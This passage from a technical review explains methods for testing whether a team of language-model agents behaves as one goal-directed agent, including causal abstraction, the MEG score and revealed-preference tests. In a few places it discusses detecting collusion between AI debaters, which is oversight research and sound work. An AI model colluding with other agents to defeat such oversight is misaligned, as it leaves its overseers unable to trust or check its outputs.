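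An example shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose the reviewer in the software team always passes drafts whose tests succeed and rejects all others. The simple model records only that a draft arrived and whether the reviewer passed it. At first 90% of drafts succeed, so the reviewer passes 90% of them. The experimenter then gives the coders harder tasks, and both rates fall to 40%. In the simple model, the reviewer appears to have become stricter in response to the harder tasks. A model that also recorded the test results would show that the reviewer's rule had not changed.

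For language models, it is unclear when the first condition holds. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. If everything the model reads is an ordinary input in the graph, the language model's rule responds to nothing, and Proposition 16 seems to rule out a collective agent. But the second condition then requires the simple model to distinguish every prompt that might affect the decision, so it is hardly simpler than the original. If the instructions and any news of changed payoffs are instead part of the context, the language model's rule does respond to them, and the proposition does not apply.

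MacDermott and colleagues raise a similar objection to Kenton and colleagues' procedure. In the mouse example, the procedure identifies an agent if the graph includes variables for the rules but not if the graph omits them, even though both graphs describe essentially the same causal model. To show with Proposition 16 that two debaters could not collude, a developer would first have to justify treating the debaters' prompts as ordinary inputs.

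### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how well a one-agent model can approximate a group. It has 1,000 citizens in five countries of 99 to 412 citizens each. Every country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but are harmed by total world pollution.

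Each intervention lowers *a* for many citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a public campaign might. In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens take part in the equilibrium. The simple model has five agents, one for each country, with utility *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². The simulation therefore tests whether each country acts as one agent, not whether the five countries together do.

The approach builds on work by Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023). In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, they train surrogate models that take less compute to run than the many-agent simulations they replace. In their epidemic example, a surrogate trained only on runs without interventions could wrongly predict the effects of interventions such as lockdowns. They therefore train on runs with interventions too, and score the surrogate by its average error over the interventions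 that policymakers care about.

If the countries play best responses to one another, each one's pollution is

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

Only the ratios *A*/*B* and *D*/*B* matter, but one equation cannot determine both. Jørgensen and colleagues assume that the interventions change *A*/*B* but not *D*/*B*. For two of the voting rules, they estimate a country's *D*/*B* from ten interventions that affect only the other countries. They then train a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict every country's *A*/*B* from the changes to the 1,000 citizens' preferences. The network serves as the intervention mapping ω, and they test it on 500 new interventions.

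The results below compare the five-agent model with a baseline that always predicts the average outcome when there is no intervention. The errors are mean absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error of five-agent model | Error of baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
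| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country picks the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. Good results were guaranteed here because adding up utilities of the form *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*² gives another of the same form, so each country is exactly the kind of agent that the simple model assumes. The remaining error comes from the neural network.

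Median voting is a better test, because the middle vote need not follow a utility function of this form. The fit is probably good because the country behaves much like its median citizen, who does have such a utility function.

Under the random dictator rule, one randomly drawn citizen decides for each country, so a single fixed utility function cannot predict the outcome beforehand. The countries could still be agents, because each one perfectly follows one citizen's utility function once the draw is known. Even the baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, because no single number can predict a random outcome well. The definition of mechanised abstraction compares whole probability distributions, so a simple model in which each country's goal is random might satisfy it. The network's predictions may be worse than the baseline's because the network has 1,000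 inputs and only 1,000 noisy examples, and so learns some of the noise.

### How free is the mapping?

A more serious problem with the successful results is that the formula for a country's pollution can reproduce any emissions exactly, given a suitable value of *A*/*B* for each country. Rearranging the formula gives that value as *A*/*B* = 2(*q* + (*D*/*B*)*Q*). For example, if a country with a *D*/*B* of 0.4 emits 2 units when the world total is 8, an *A*/*B* of 10.4 accounts for this, because 10.4/2 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.

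The same calculation works for every intervention. Any voting rule without randomness therefore fits the five-agent model perfectly under some intervention mapping. This includes an absurd rule that makes countries pollute more when their citizens want less pollution, because the mapping can raise a country's *A*/*B* whenever its citizens' values of *a* fall.

The figures of 95.0% and 88.6% therefore measure how well a network can learn the mapping from 1,000 examples and apply it to new ones. This is some evidence of unity, because the mapping is probably easier to learn for a country that acts consistently. But the baseline ignores the intervention. A network that predicted pollution directly, without assuming any agents, might do just as well, and the simulation does not include that comparison.

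A stricter test would require a country's *A*/*B* to depend only on its own citizens' preferences. If an intervention changed preferences in other countries, the country's own pollution would have to fall by a fixed amount for each extra unit of world pollution. A divided country could easily break this pattern.

Beckers and Halpern warned that a separate mapping for interventions can hide important differences between models. In their stricter definitions, the value mapping determines which interventions match. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes the looser notion, which allows a separate mapping, as "arguably too flexible". Jørgensen and colleagues restrict the intervention mapping ω only by the choice of which variables belong together, and argue that any further restrictions should depend on the application. This is reasonable for a general definition, but it leaves the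 experimenter to decide which mappings would count as cheating.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a flexible enough mapping can make any algorithm a valid summary of any neural network that solves the same task. They also tested language models on naming the recipient in sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. With a flexible enough mapping, they could match an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to models with random, untrained weights. They could also match it to small trained models that had failed to learn the task. Mappings restricted to linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

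Sutter and colleagues tested the mappings on examples not used in training. Good performance on new data, including the 500 test interventions in the voting simulation, therefore does not fully validate a mapping.

Méloux and colleagues recommend assigning each detailed variable to at most one summary variable, scrambling the variables left out, and intervening on several variables at once. They acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived mapping can still pass. For a software team, the simplest additional precaution is to fix both mappings before collecting data. For example, halving the team's budget would correspond to halving the single agent's budget, and the single agent's utility function would stay the same throughout.

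A test of this kind can be small, since about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken summary in most of Méloux and colleagues' systems. Rare errors take more interventions to find. In one series of tests, detecting an error that affected one input in every *n* took about 2.5*n* interventions. At that rate, exposing a one-agent model of the software team that fails in one situation out of 50 would take about 125 interventions. The experimenter would also have to repeat each intervention several times, because language models' outputs vary from run to run.

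### Applying the test to language-model teams

The definitions describe the outcomes a system can settle into, but not how it reaches them. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that agents learning at the same time may never settle, because each keeps adjusting to the others and their policies can cycle. The software team may have the same problem on a smaller scale if the planner revises the plan after every review and the reviewer changes its standards after every revision.

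The framework can allow for agents whose policies are not exact best responses by using a looser rationality relation, which accepts any policy whose payoff is within some margin of the best. The margin must be small, or the test will count poor policies as rational. With a margin of 1, a single agent that kept both coders on the old version of the interface would count as rational, although it gave up half the available payoff.

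For large systems, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating each agent's whole policy as one move in a larger game. A modeller would then study a table of payoffs for combinations of policies instead of every action in every run. They also propose using the framework to look for collusion between debaters and for group goals in networks of language-model agents that share a memory or an environment. These proposals appear in a short appendix, which reports no experiments.

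Nobody appears to have published a study applying the test to a team of language-model agents since the paper came out in spring 2026. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, lists emergent collective agency among the risks. It cites work on shared conventions and combined capabilities as support, but neither shows that a group acts as one agent.

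The game with the two coders would be an inexpensive first test. An experimenter could tell two language-model agents the payoffs, prevent them from communicating, and give them a log in which both had always used the old version. If each agent plays a best response to what the log leads it to expect, both will stay with the old version. If one agent with a single goal is a good model of the pair, both will switch to the new version in the first round.

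## How well does a single goal predict what the team does?

Real teams will rarely give such a clean result. Two language-model coders might both switch to the new version in most runs but make different choices in the rest. A test that accepts only exact agreement would reject the one-agent model, even if that model predicted the pair's behaviour better than any other. MacDermott and colleagues offer a graded alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing.

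### How the score works

MEG starts from a candidate utility function. An agent that pursues it may still make mistakes, so the method needs a prediction for every level of success. For each achievable expected utility, the analyst takes the most random policy that achieves it, which assumes only the goal and the level of success. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. From these policies, the analyst picks the one that best predicts what the system does and subtracts the score of random guessing from its score.

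The score of a prediction is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that occurred. A prediction that was certain and right scores 0, and worse predictions have more negative scores. Write *m*(*a* | *o*) for the probability that a maximum entropy policy *m* gives to action *a* after observation *o*, and *k* for the number of available actions. Then

MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*a* | *o*) − log(1/*k*) ) ],

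where the sum runs over the system's decisions and E averages over its actual behaviour. For a single decision, the maximum entropy policies have the form

*m*(*a* | *o*) = exp(*β* E[*U* | *a*, *o*]) / Σ exp(*β* E[*U* | *a*′, *o*]),

where the sum covers every available action *a*′. At *β* = 0 the policy is random, and as *β* grows it picks the best action more and more reliably.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction has *β* = log 2, which gives the cheese's direction a weight of 2 and the other direction ½, so the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average score of this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese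 has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

Fitting *β* to the data also stops the units of utility from affecting the result. If the analyst fixed *β* at 1, the model would give the mouse an 88% chance of finding the cheese. Doubling both utilities would raise this to 98%, so a mouse that always found the cheese would seem more goal-directed only because the units had changed. MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling a utility function or adding a constant to it leaves MEG unchanged.

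MEG is provably zero for random behaviour and at most the sum of log *k* over all decisions, where *k* is the number of options at each decision. A team that makes 100 two-way choices can score up to 69, so raw scores for short and long tasks are not comparable.

Another of their theorems shows that if a system's actions affect one variable only through another, its MEG score is at least as high for goals about the intermediate variable as for goals about the final one. For example, if the software team affects the customer's payment only through the finished program, MEG cannot show that the team is working for the money rather than for the program. To show that, the experimenter would have to break the link between the program and the payment, as in the earlier test of the reviewer.

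### What happened in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it a square upwards. The agent gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 on any other square. They extended the goal to cover up to four squares and scored an optimal policy for each version. They also trained a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy.

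| Goal squares | MEG for the true goal | Highest MEG the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying, although the score rises slightly at the last step. The search still finds high scores because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal covering only those squares predicts that policy better. In the first row the search scored lower than the true goal, which shows that its result is only a lower bound on the best possible score.

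In another experiment, the agent took some of its actions at random. MEG for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 2.4 with 10% random actions, and to 0.04 with 60%. The fall was probably this sharp because maximum entropy policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas an agent acting at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour. A software team that works well but occasionally deletes the whole codebase might score poorly for the same reason.

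### One agent or two?

MEG's definition allows a set of decisions, so an analyst can score a whole team's actions against one utility function. However, Jørgensen and colleagues point out that neither MEG nor similar measures formally account for collective agents. If two members cannot see each other's choices, MEG models those choices as independent, so it cannot represent coordination between them. To model the pair as one agent, the analyst has to treat their joint action as a single decision, with four options if each member has two.

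The following example is invented for illustration. Two coders each choose 0 or 1, and their product works only if both choose 1. The one-agent model has a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it gives the three failing combinations equal probability. The two-agent model gives each coder its own probability of choosing 1 and treats their mistakes as independent. In both cases below, the pair succeeds 81% of the time.

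| Choices of the two coders | Independent mistakes | Evenly spread failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 1 and 0 | 9% | 6.33% |
| 0 and 1 | 9% | 6.33% |
| 0 and 0 | 1% | 6.33% |
| **Average log-probability, one-agent model** | −0.695 | −0.695 |
| **Average log-probability, two-agent model** | −0.650 | −0.760 |

The one-agent figure is 0.81 × log 0.81 + 0.19 × log(0.19/3) = −0.695 in both columns. With independent mistakes, each coder chooses 1 in 90% of runs. The two-agent figure is then 2 × (0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = −0.650, so the two-agent model predicts better. With evenly spread failures, each coder chooses 1 in 87.33% of runs. The two-agent figure falls to 2 × (0.8733 × log 0.8733 + 0.1267 × log 0.1267) = −0.760, so the one-agent model predicts better.

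Random guessing scores log ¼ = −1.386, so the pair's MEG as a single agent is 0.69 in both cases. A high score for a joint goal is therefore not enough to show that the pair acts as one agent. Testing that requires comparing the single-agent model with a model of separate agents. After 100 runs, the better model would typically be about 90 times as likely as the other in the first case and about 670 times as likely in the second.

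If both coders always chose 1, both models would predict them perfectly, so the test could not distinguish between the models. The experimenter can learn how a flawless team is structured only by making the task harder or changing it.

The comparison also detects the earlier pair of coders that gets stuck on the old version of an interface. The best one-agent model gives that outcome a probability of only 26%, because the outcome's payoff of 1 is barely better than the 0.75 expected from random choices, so the pair's MEG as one agent is 0.04. Each coder plays a best response to the other, so the two-agent model reaches the maximum MEG of 1.39.

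A higher score for the one-agent model can still be misleading if the coders act alike only because they read the same text. Suppose a faulty instruction reaches both coders in 19% of runs and makes both choose 0. The one-agent model again scores −0.695, and the two-agent model drops to −0.972. To correct for this, the analyst should include the instruction among the observations in both models. The analyst should also compare the models on new runs, because a model with a separate goal for each member has more freedom to fit old ones.

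### Other models of a whole group

A single goal could predict a team's actions better than random guessing even if the team were only following a fixed workflow and had no goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a harder test. They compare two hypotheses about a system, that it is an agent, which acts to reach a goal, or that it is a device, which responds to its current input by a fixed rule. They give the two equal probabilities at the start and update them by Bayes' rule as they watch the system behave.

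In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent models, the triangle's goal is to reach one of the balloons. Under the device models, its direction depends only on its last move and whatever is in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules, even without randomness.

| What the triangle does | Log-probability as a device | Log-probability as an agent |
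|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | −83.5 | −72.0 |
| Runs in circles | −18.0 | −37.5 |
| Follows the walls | −20.1 | −45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | −64.5 | −30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | −141.6 | −144.1 |

The slow route is still classified as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach by following a simple rule. The agent model's score for the triangle that changes goals comes from a version that allows occasional goal switches. Without them, the score is −92.1 and the device model fits better. A model of a software team whose customer changes the requirements halfway through would also need to allow goal switches.

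For a team, the natural device is the workflow, with rules such as "if the tests fail, return the draft". A fair comparison would therefore include at least three descriptions of the team: one agent, several agents and a script. Orseau and colleagues assume that the system has already been clearly identified, so their method compares descriptions of a team but does not find its boundary.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, can also be applied to groups, but the inferred reward may describe individual members rather than the group. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, assume that all members are interchangeable and see only their surroundings. They prove that all members then assign the same value to a given observation, so the problem reduces to learning one reward function for a typical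 member.

Šošić and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated particles that steer towards their neighbours' average direction, and on a grid of 10,000 simulated atoms that copy the majority around them. The learned rewards favoured agreement with neighbours, and agents trained on these rewards closely reproduced the original swarm's behaviour. This is good evidence that a goal for each member can explain a swarm's behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of showing that the swarm itself has a goal. They concede that, for an arbitrary system, they cannot exclude a central controller that sees everything and instructs the members.

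Researchers in active inference try to model the group as a whole. In this theory, an agent has a model of what causes its observations, updates its beliefs by approximately Bayesian reasoning, and acts to bring about the observations it expects or prefers. Some proponents hold that groups of such agents automatically form larger agents of the same kind.

*Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (Heins, Klein and colleagues, 2022) examined this claim in a model from physics. Each agent is either up or down and treats its neighbours' states as evidence about a hidden common state. It then goes up with probability equal to its belief that the hidden state is up. With no initial bias and a trust setting of 0.5, an agent with two more neighbours up than down goes up with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88.

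Heins and colleagues proved that such a population of agents behaves exactly like a Boltzmann machine, a network that can infer the likely states of some of its units when the others are fixed. The group as a whole therefore performs a kind of inference. But the equivalence fails if two agents trust each other to different degrees, if agents update at the same time instead of in turn, or if they use a different model of their neighbours. All three probably apply to a software team, since coders work in parallel and may trust the reviewer more than the reviewer trusts them. Even when the equivalence holds, Heins and colleagues describe the group as passive because it does not act on what it infers. Their result therefore contradicts the claim that such systems are active agents at every scale.

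*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, October 2026) simulates fish schools using an established model in which fish prefer dark water but cannot tell which direction is darker. Each fish slows down in the dark and follows simple rules for staying with its neighbours. If fish on the left are slower than fish on the right, this indicates that the water is darker on the left. Heins modelled the school as a single observer that infers the direction of darkness from these differences in speed. The model combines this inference with the school's previous heading to predict where the school will go next.

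With 64 fish, the inferred direction was almost exactly right, with an average cosine of 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). With 256 fish, the average cosine fell to 0.54, because the direction of darkness can vary across a large school. Shuffling the speeds among nearby fish reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the estimate depends on the differences in speed. The school-level model's predictions of the school's movement got worse as schools grew, and the model also became overconfident. At 128 fish, its squared errors were about three times as large as it predicted.

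Heins names results that would count against the account, including uncertainty that doesn't track the actual errors. By that standard, the account already partly fails for large schools. He also says a direct test would identify physical quantities in the school that carry its beliefs and check that they change as the inference model requires. The study compares predicted headings with shuffled ones. This shows that the school-level model is informative, but not that it predicts better than a model of separate fish. The separate-fish model would be hard to beat here because it is the program that generated the data.

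### Is the goal only in the observer's description?

All these methods depend on the observer's choices, and Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measurement can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now or relief from hunger, and in a simple maze these goals all predict the same run. Similarly, a software team might aim for a working program, a program that passes the tests or a satisfied reviewer.

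They add that the difficulty grows when there are several agents. In their example, two mice compete for cheese, and one sees the other turn away from it. The other mouse might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, so the first must model its rival, which is also modelling the first. The number of steps needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes it hard to predict from scratch what separate agents will do. It matters less for the comparison between one agent and two, because the analyst can observe each member's policy and treat it as part of the other's environment.

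*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the argument from goals to agency as a whole. An analyst can count a person's stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, and can likewise choose whether a team includes the program that schedules its work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

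*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, accepts this dependence but defends the measurement. It argues that a measure such as MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because researchers must state which goals they are considering. A good score then shows that some goal fits the behaviour, not that the agent actually has that goal. Once two observers agree on the variables, the candidate models and the runs, they will calculate the same log-probabilities whatever they think about agency, so they can settle whether a one-agent or a two-agent model predicts the coders better. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

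Choosing the variables is harder. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests choosing a frame by its predictive or explanatory power, but raw scores aren't enough to make that choice. Suppose the log of the two coders records only whether the product worked. Both models then give success a probability of 81% and score −0.486, which is better than any figure in the earlier table. The scores improve only because there is less to predict, and the log no longer contains the evidence that distinguished the models.

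### Variables, changed conditions and cost

Too much detail about the wrong variables is also a problem. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum MEG for some goal defined over its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on goals about the text it outputs. Restricting the software team's candidate goals to features and budget avoids this, but the log should still record each member's choices. A low score may only mean that nobody measured the variable the team is trying to affect.

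MEG also applies only to the conditions under which the analyst observed the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG after interventions as well, to separate real goals from ones that happen to fit the observed behavior.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a single agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, walk through grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. In one layout the agent needed a key to open a door, and it always reached the goal. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Nobody could have discovered this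 attraction from the runs with a door, because the agent needed the key there.

The same agent made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Arghal and colleagues warn that such failures may reflect limited ability rather than a weaker goal. The same ambiguity arises when a team is modeled as one agent, if the team fails more often on harder tasks.

Computing MEG for a known goal is simple in a small environment. The analyst raises *β* if the real system achieves more utility than the model and lowers it if it achieves less, until the two match. The analyst doesn't need an explicit causal model but must be able to run other policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. When the goal is unknown, the search for a utility function may not find the best one.

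Modeling a team as one agent takes more computation because the model must consider every combination of the members' actions. If four members each have ten options, there are 10,000 combinations at every step, compared with 40 separate options for four independent agents. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, but they warn that large environments may be intractable.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that takes less computation. They generate some policies by optimising randomly chosen rewards and others at random, then train a classifier to tell them apart. A policy counts as more goal-directed if the classifier assigns a higher probability that it came from optimisation. They also use sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because earning them tends to require planning ahead.

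In small random environments, the most useful clue that a policy had been optimised was that it stayed in the same state less often. Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models that had learned from either a few words of each answer or all of them. The classifiers could still tell the two kinds of model apart when tested on a different set of mathematics problems. Calling that a measure of goal-directedness is a stretch, since a model trained on one word per answer need not plan further ahead than any other. For teams, a more useful classifier would distinguish joint policies produced by one optimiser from those produced by several separate optimisers.

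## Do the team's choices fit one consistent set of preferences?

Measures like MEG require a candidate goal, and a search for one may miss the goal that fits best. Economists can check whether any goal fits, without naming it, by testing whether somebody's purchases at different prices contradict one another. For a team of AI agents, the same check shows whether a single buyer with fixed preferences could have made all the team's purchases.

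### Contradictory purchases

Suppose the software team can use 5 units of its computing budget for extra testing and extra features. On Monday, a unit of testing takes 1 unit of the budget and a feature takes 2. On Tuesday, a unit of testing takes 2 and a feature takes 1.

| | Cost of 1 testing and 2 features | Cost of 2 testing and 1 feature | What the team buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 4 | 1 testing and 2 features |
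| Tuesday | 4 | 5 | 2 testing and 1 feature |

On each day, the team could have bought the other day's bundle and had 1 unit left over. If more is always better, it must have preferred Monday's bundle on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday, so no fixed preferences explain both purchases.

Economists call bundle A directly revealed preferred to bundle B if the buyer chose A when B cost no more. The preference is strict if B cost less. Contradictions can also arise across a chain of purchases. Suppose the team now has 7 units and can also buy documentation. Bundle A is 1 testing and 2 features, B is 1 feature and 2 documentation, and C is 2 testing and 1 documentation.

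| Prices of testing, features and documentation | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | What the team buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 | A |
| 2, 3, 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | B |
| 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | C |

These purchases are inconsistent as a set, though no two of them contradict each other. The team chose A over B and B over C, which indirectly reveals a preference for A over C, but it then bought C when A was cheaper.

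The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids contradictions of both kinds. If A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, the buyer must never choose B when A costs less. Write *x*ₜ for the bundle bought at prices *p*ₜ, and *p*ₜ·*x* for the cost of a bundle *x* at those prices. GARP then requires that

if *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ, then *p*ₛ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ.

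### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

By Afriat's theorem (1967), a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and increasing utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as everything else the buyer could have afforded. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that once an AI system's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same data can show them to be inconsistent with maximising utility.

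The theorem also gives an equivalent test, which is to look for a utility *u*ₜ for each purchase and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra unit of budget, such that

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ(*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ) for every pair of purchases.

For the purchases on Monday (1) and Tuesday (2), this requires *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

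This test avoids the triviality problem, in which any behaviour maximises some utility function, by restricting the function. Utility may depend only on the quantities bought and must rise with them. This excludes constant functions and functions built from the log of a particular run.

One mistaken choice can violate GARP, so researchers usually also report how serious the violations are. To calculate Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, they multiply every budget by the same factor *e* before working out what the buyer could have afforded. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. On both Monday and Tuesday, the team spent 5 when the other bundle cost 4, so the index is 4/5 = 0.8. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) interpret the shortfall from 1 as the largest share of the budget that the buyer wastes through inconsistent choices,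 which is 20% here.

The index can miss a contradiction that involves an exact tie. Suppose both goods had cost 1 on Monday, so the team's bundle and the one it turned down each cost 3. Tuesday's purchase would still contradict Monday's. But shrinking the budgets by any amount makes Monday's rejected bundle unaffordable, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that such ties almost never occur if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, the buyer spends the whole budget, and each purchase depends only on its own prices and budget. With whole-number prices, the experimenter should also check GARP directly.

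### Running the test on a team

The experimenter should define the team's choice as what its four members actually bought with the shared budget, totaled from the logs. A plan that the coders ignore doesn't count. If the team leaves part of the budget unspent, the experimenter can treat the savings as another good with a price of 1.

The experimenter varies the prices by changing how much of the budget each test run or feature uses, and tells every member about the change. The customer's request and the members' instructions should stay the same, because a different request could give the team a good reason to choose something else.

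If the team always spends its whole budget, cutting that budget from 100 to 50 at fixed prices cannot reveal a contradiction in its choices. With 100 units the team can buy anything it could buy with 50, but with 50 it can never buy the bundle it chose with 100. To make a contradiction possible, relative prices have to change so that each budget can buy some bundle the other cannot.

Andrews recommends giving a model one role for each batch of questions and checking consistency only within that role, since it isn't clear that a forecaster and an economist should agree. For a team, this means keeping all four roles fixed. A harder test would put a different member in charge of the spending in each run and check whether the pooled purchases are still consistent, as they should be if the team has one goal.

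### Would random choosers pass?

A test is informative only if a buyer choosing at random would probably fail it. On the Monday and Tuesday budgets, a random buyer would contradict itself only if it spent less than a third on testing on Monday and less than a third on features on Tuesday. If all divisions are equally likely, the chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the buyer would pass 89% of the time. Passing on these two budgets would therefore be very weak evidence of consistent preferences.

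Using more budgets makes the test much better at detecting random choices. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 25 budgets with two goods, and 99.9% of its simulated random buyers violated GARP.

Adding goods, by contrast, makes the test easier to pass by chance. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that for any fixed number of budgets, the share of random buyers that pass approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that prices stay within bounds and keep varying between goods. To fail, a buyer must choose at least one bundle that leans heavily towards goods that are relatively cheap at another purchase's prices. Random spending over many goods is usually too evenly spread for that.

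In simulations with price variation taken from grocery data, more than 90% of random buyers passed GARP with ten budgets and nine goods. Even with 50 budgets, 95% passed when there were 20 goods. Andrews expects GARP tests of language models to be more demanding in richer settings than in Chen and colleagues' two-good tasks. That is plausible for more budgets, but Crawford and Tian's result suggests that adding goods makes the tests less demanding.

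For the software team, this is a reason to offer two or three goods instead of pricing every kind of action separately. Less variation in prices also makes the test harder for random buyers to pass, because the budgets overlap more closely. With 25 budgets, halving the spread of prices raised from 14 to 42 the number of goods at which 90% of random buyers pass. An adaptive design, which rescales each new budget so that the previous bundle is just affordable, did worse than random budgets, with 97% of random buyers passing compared with 77% when there were 20 budgets and ten goods.

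To test for unity, the experimenter needs to know how often two members with different goals would pass, so random spending is also the wrong comparison. Suppose one coder always spends 20% of the budget on testing and the reviewer always spends 80%. Each is consistent alone. If the coder controls the budget on Monday and the reviewer on Tuesday, they make the contradictory purchases in the first table. If they swap days, the reviewer buys 4 units of testing and half a feature, and the coder buys half a unit of testing and 4 features. Neither could have afforded the other's bundle, so the team passes.

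In simulations, *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) paired consumers with fixed spending shares like these. Even when the shares differed by 60 percentage points, as they do for this coder and reviewer, the pairs violated GARP in fewer than 9% of draws. An experimenter should therefore first try the chosen budgets on a deliberately divided team, and change them if that team satisfies GARP.

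### When the answers vary

A team of language models may buy different bundles when it faces the same prices twice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that such variation is not necessarily irrational. A decision-maker might have one preference ordering and make occasional errors, or have several orderings and switch between them from one judgement to the next.

The simplest approach is to run the full set of 25 budgets, calculate the index, and repeat this about 100 times to see how much the index varies. Averaging the purchases at each price before calculating the index would be a mistake, because a team that divided its money at random would spend half on each good on average, and those averages are perfectly consistent.

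*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies two standards to language models' choices between pairs of options. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a language model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then it chooses A over C at least half the time. The mixture model requires only that the observed frequencies could result from drawing a complete ranking of the options at random for each choice.

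A divided team can satisfy the mixture model. Suppose the planner ranks three options ABC, a coder ranks them BCA and the reviewer ranks them CAB, and one of them, chosen at random, decides each run. The team's choices fit the model exactly but violate weak stochastic transitivity, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Fitting the model is therefore no evidence that the team acts as one agent. A failure to fit is more informative, because it rules out both a single agent that switches between rankings and a group in which a random member with a fixed ranking decides.

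### Results for language models

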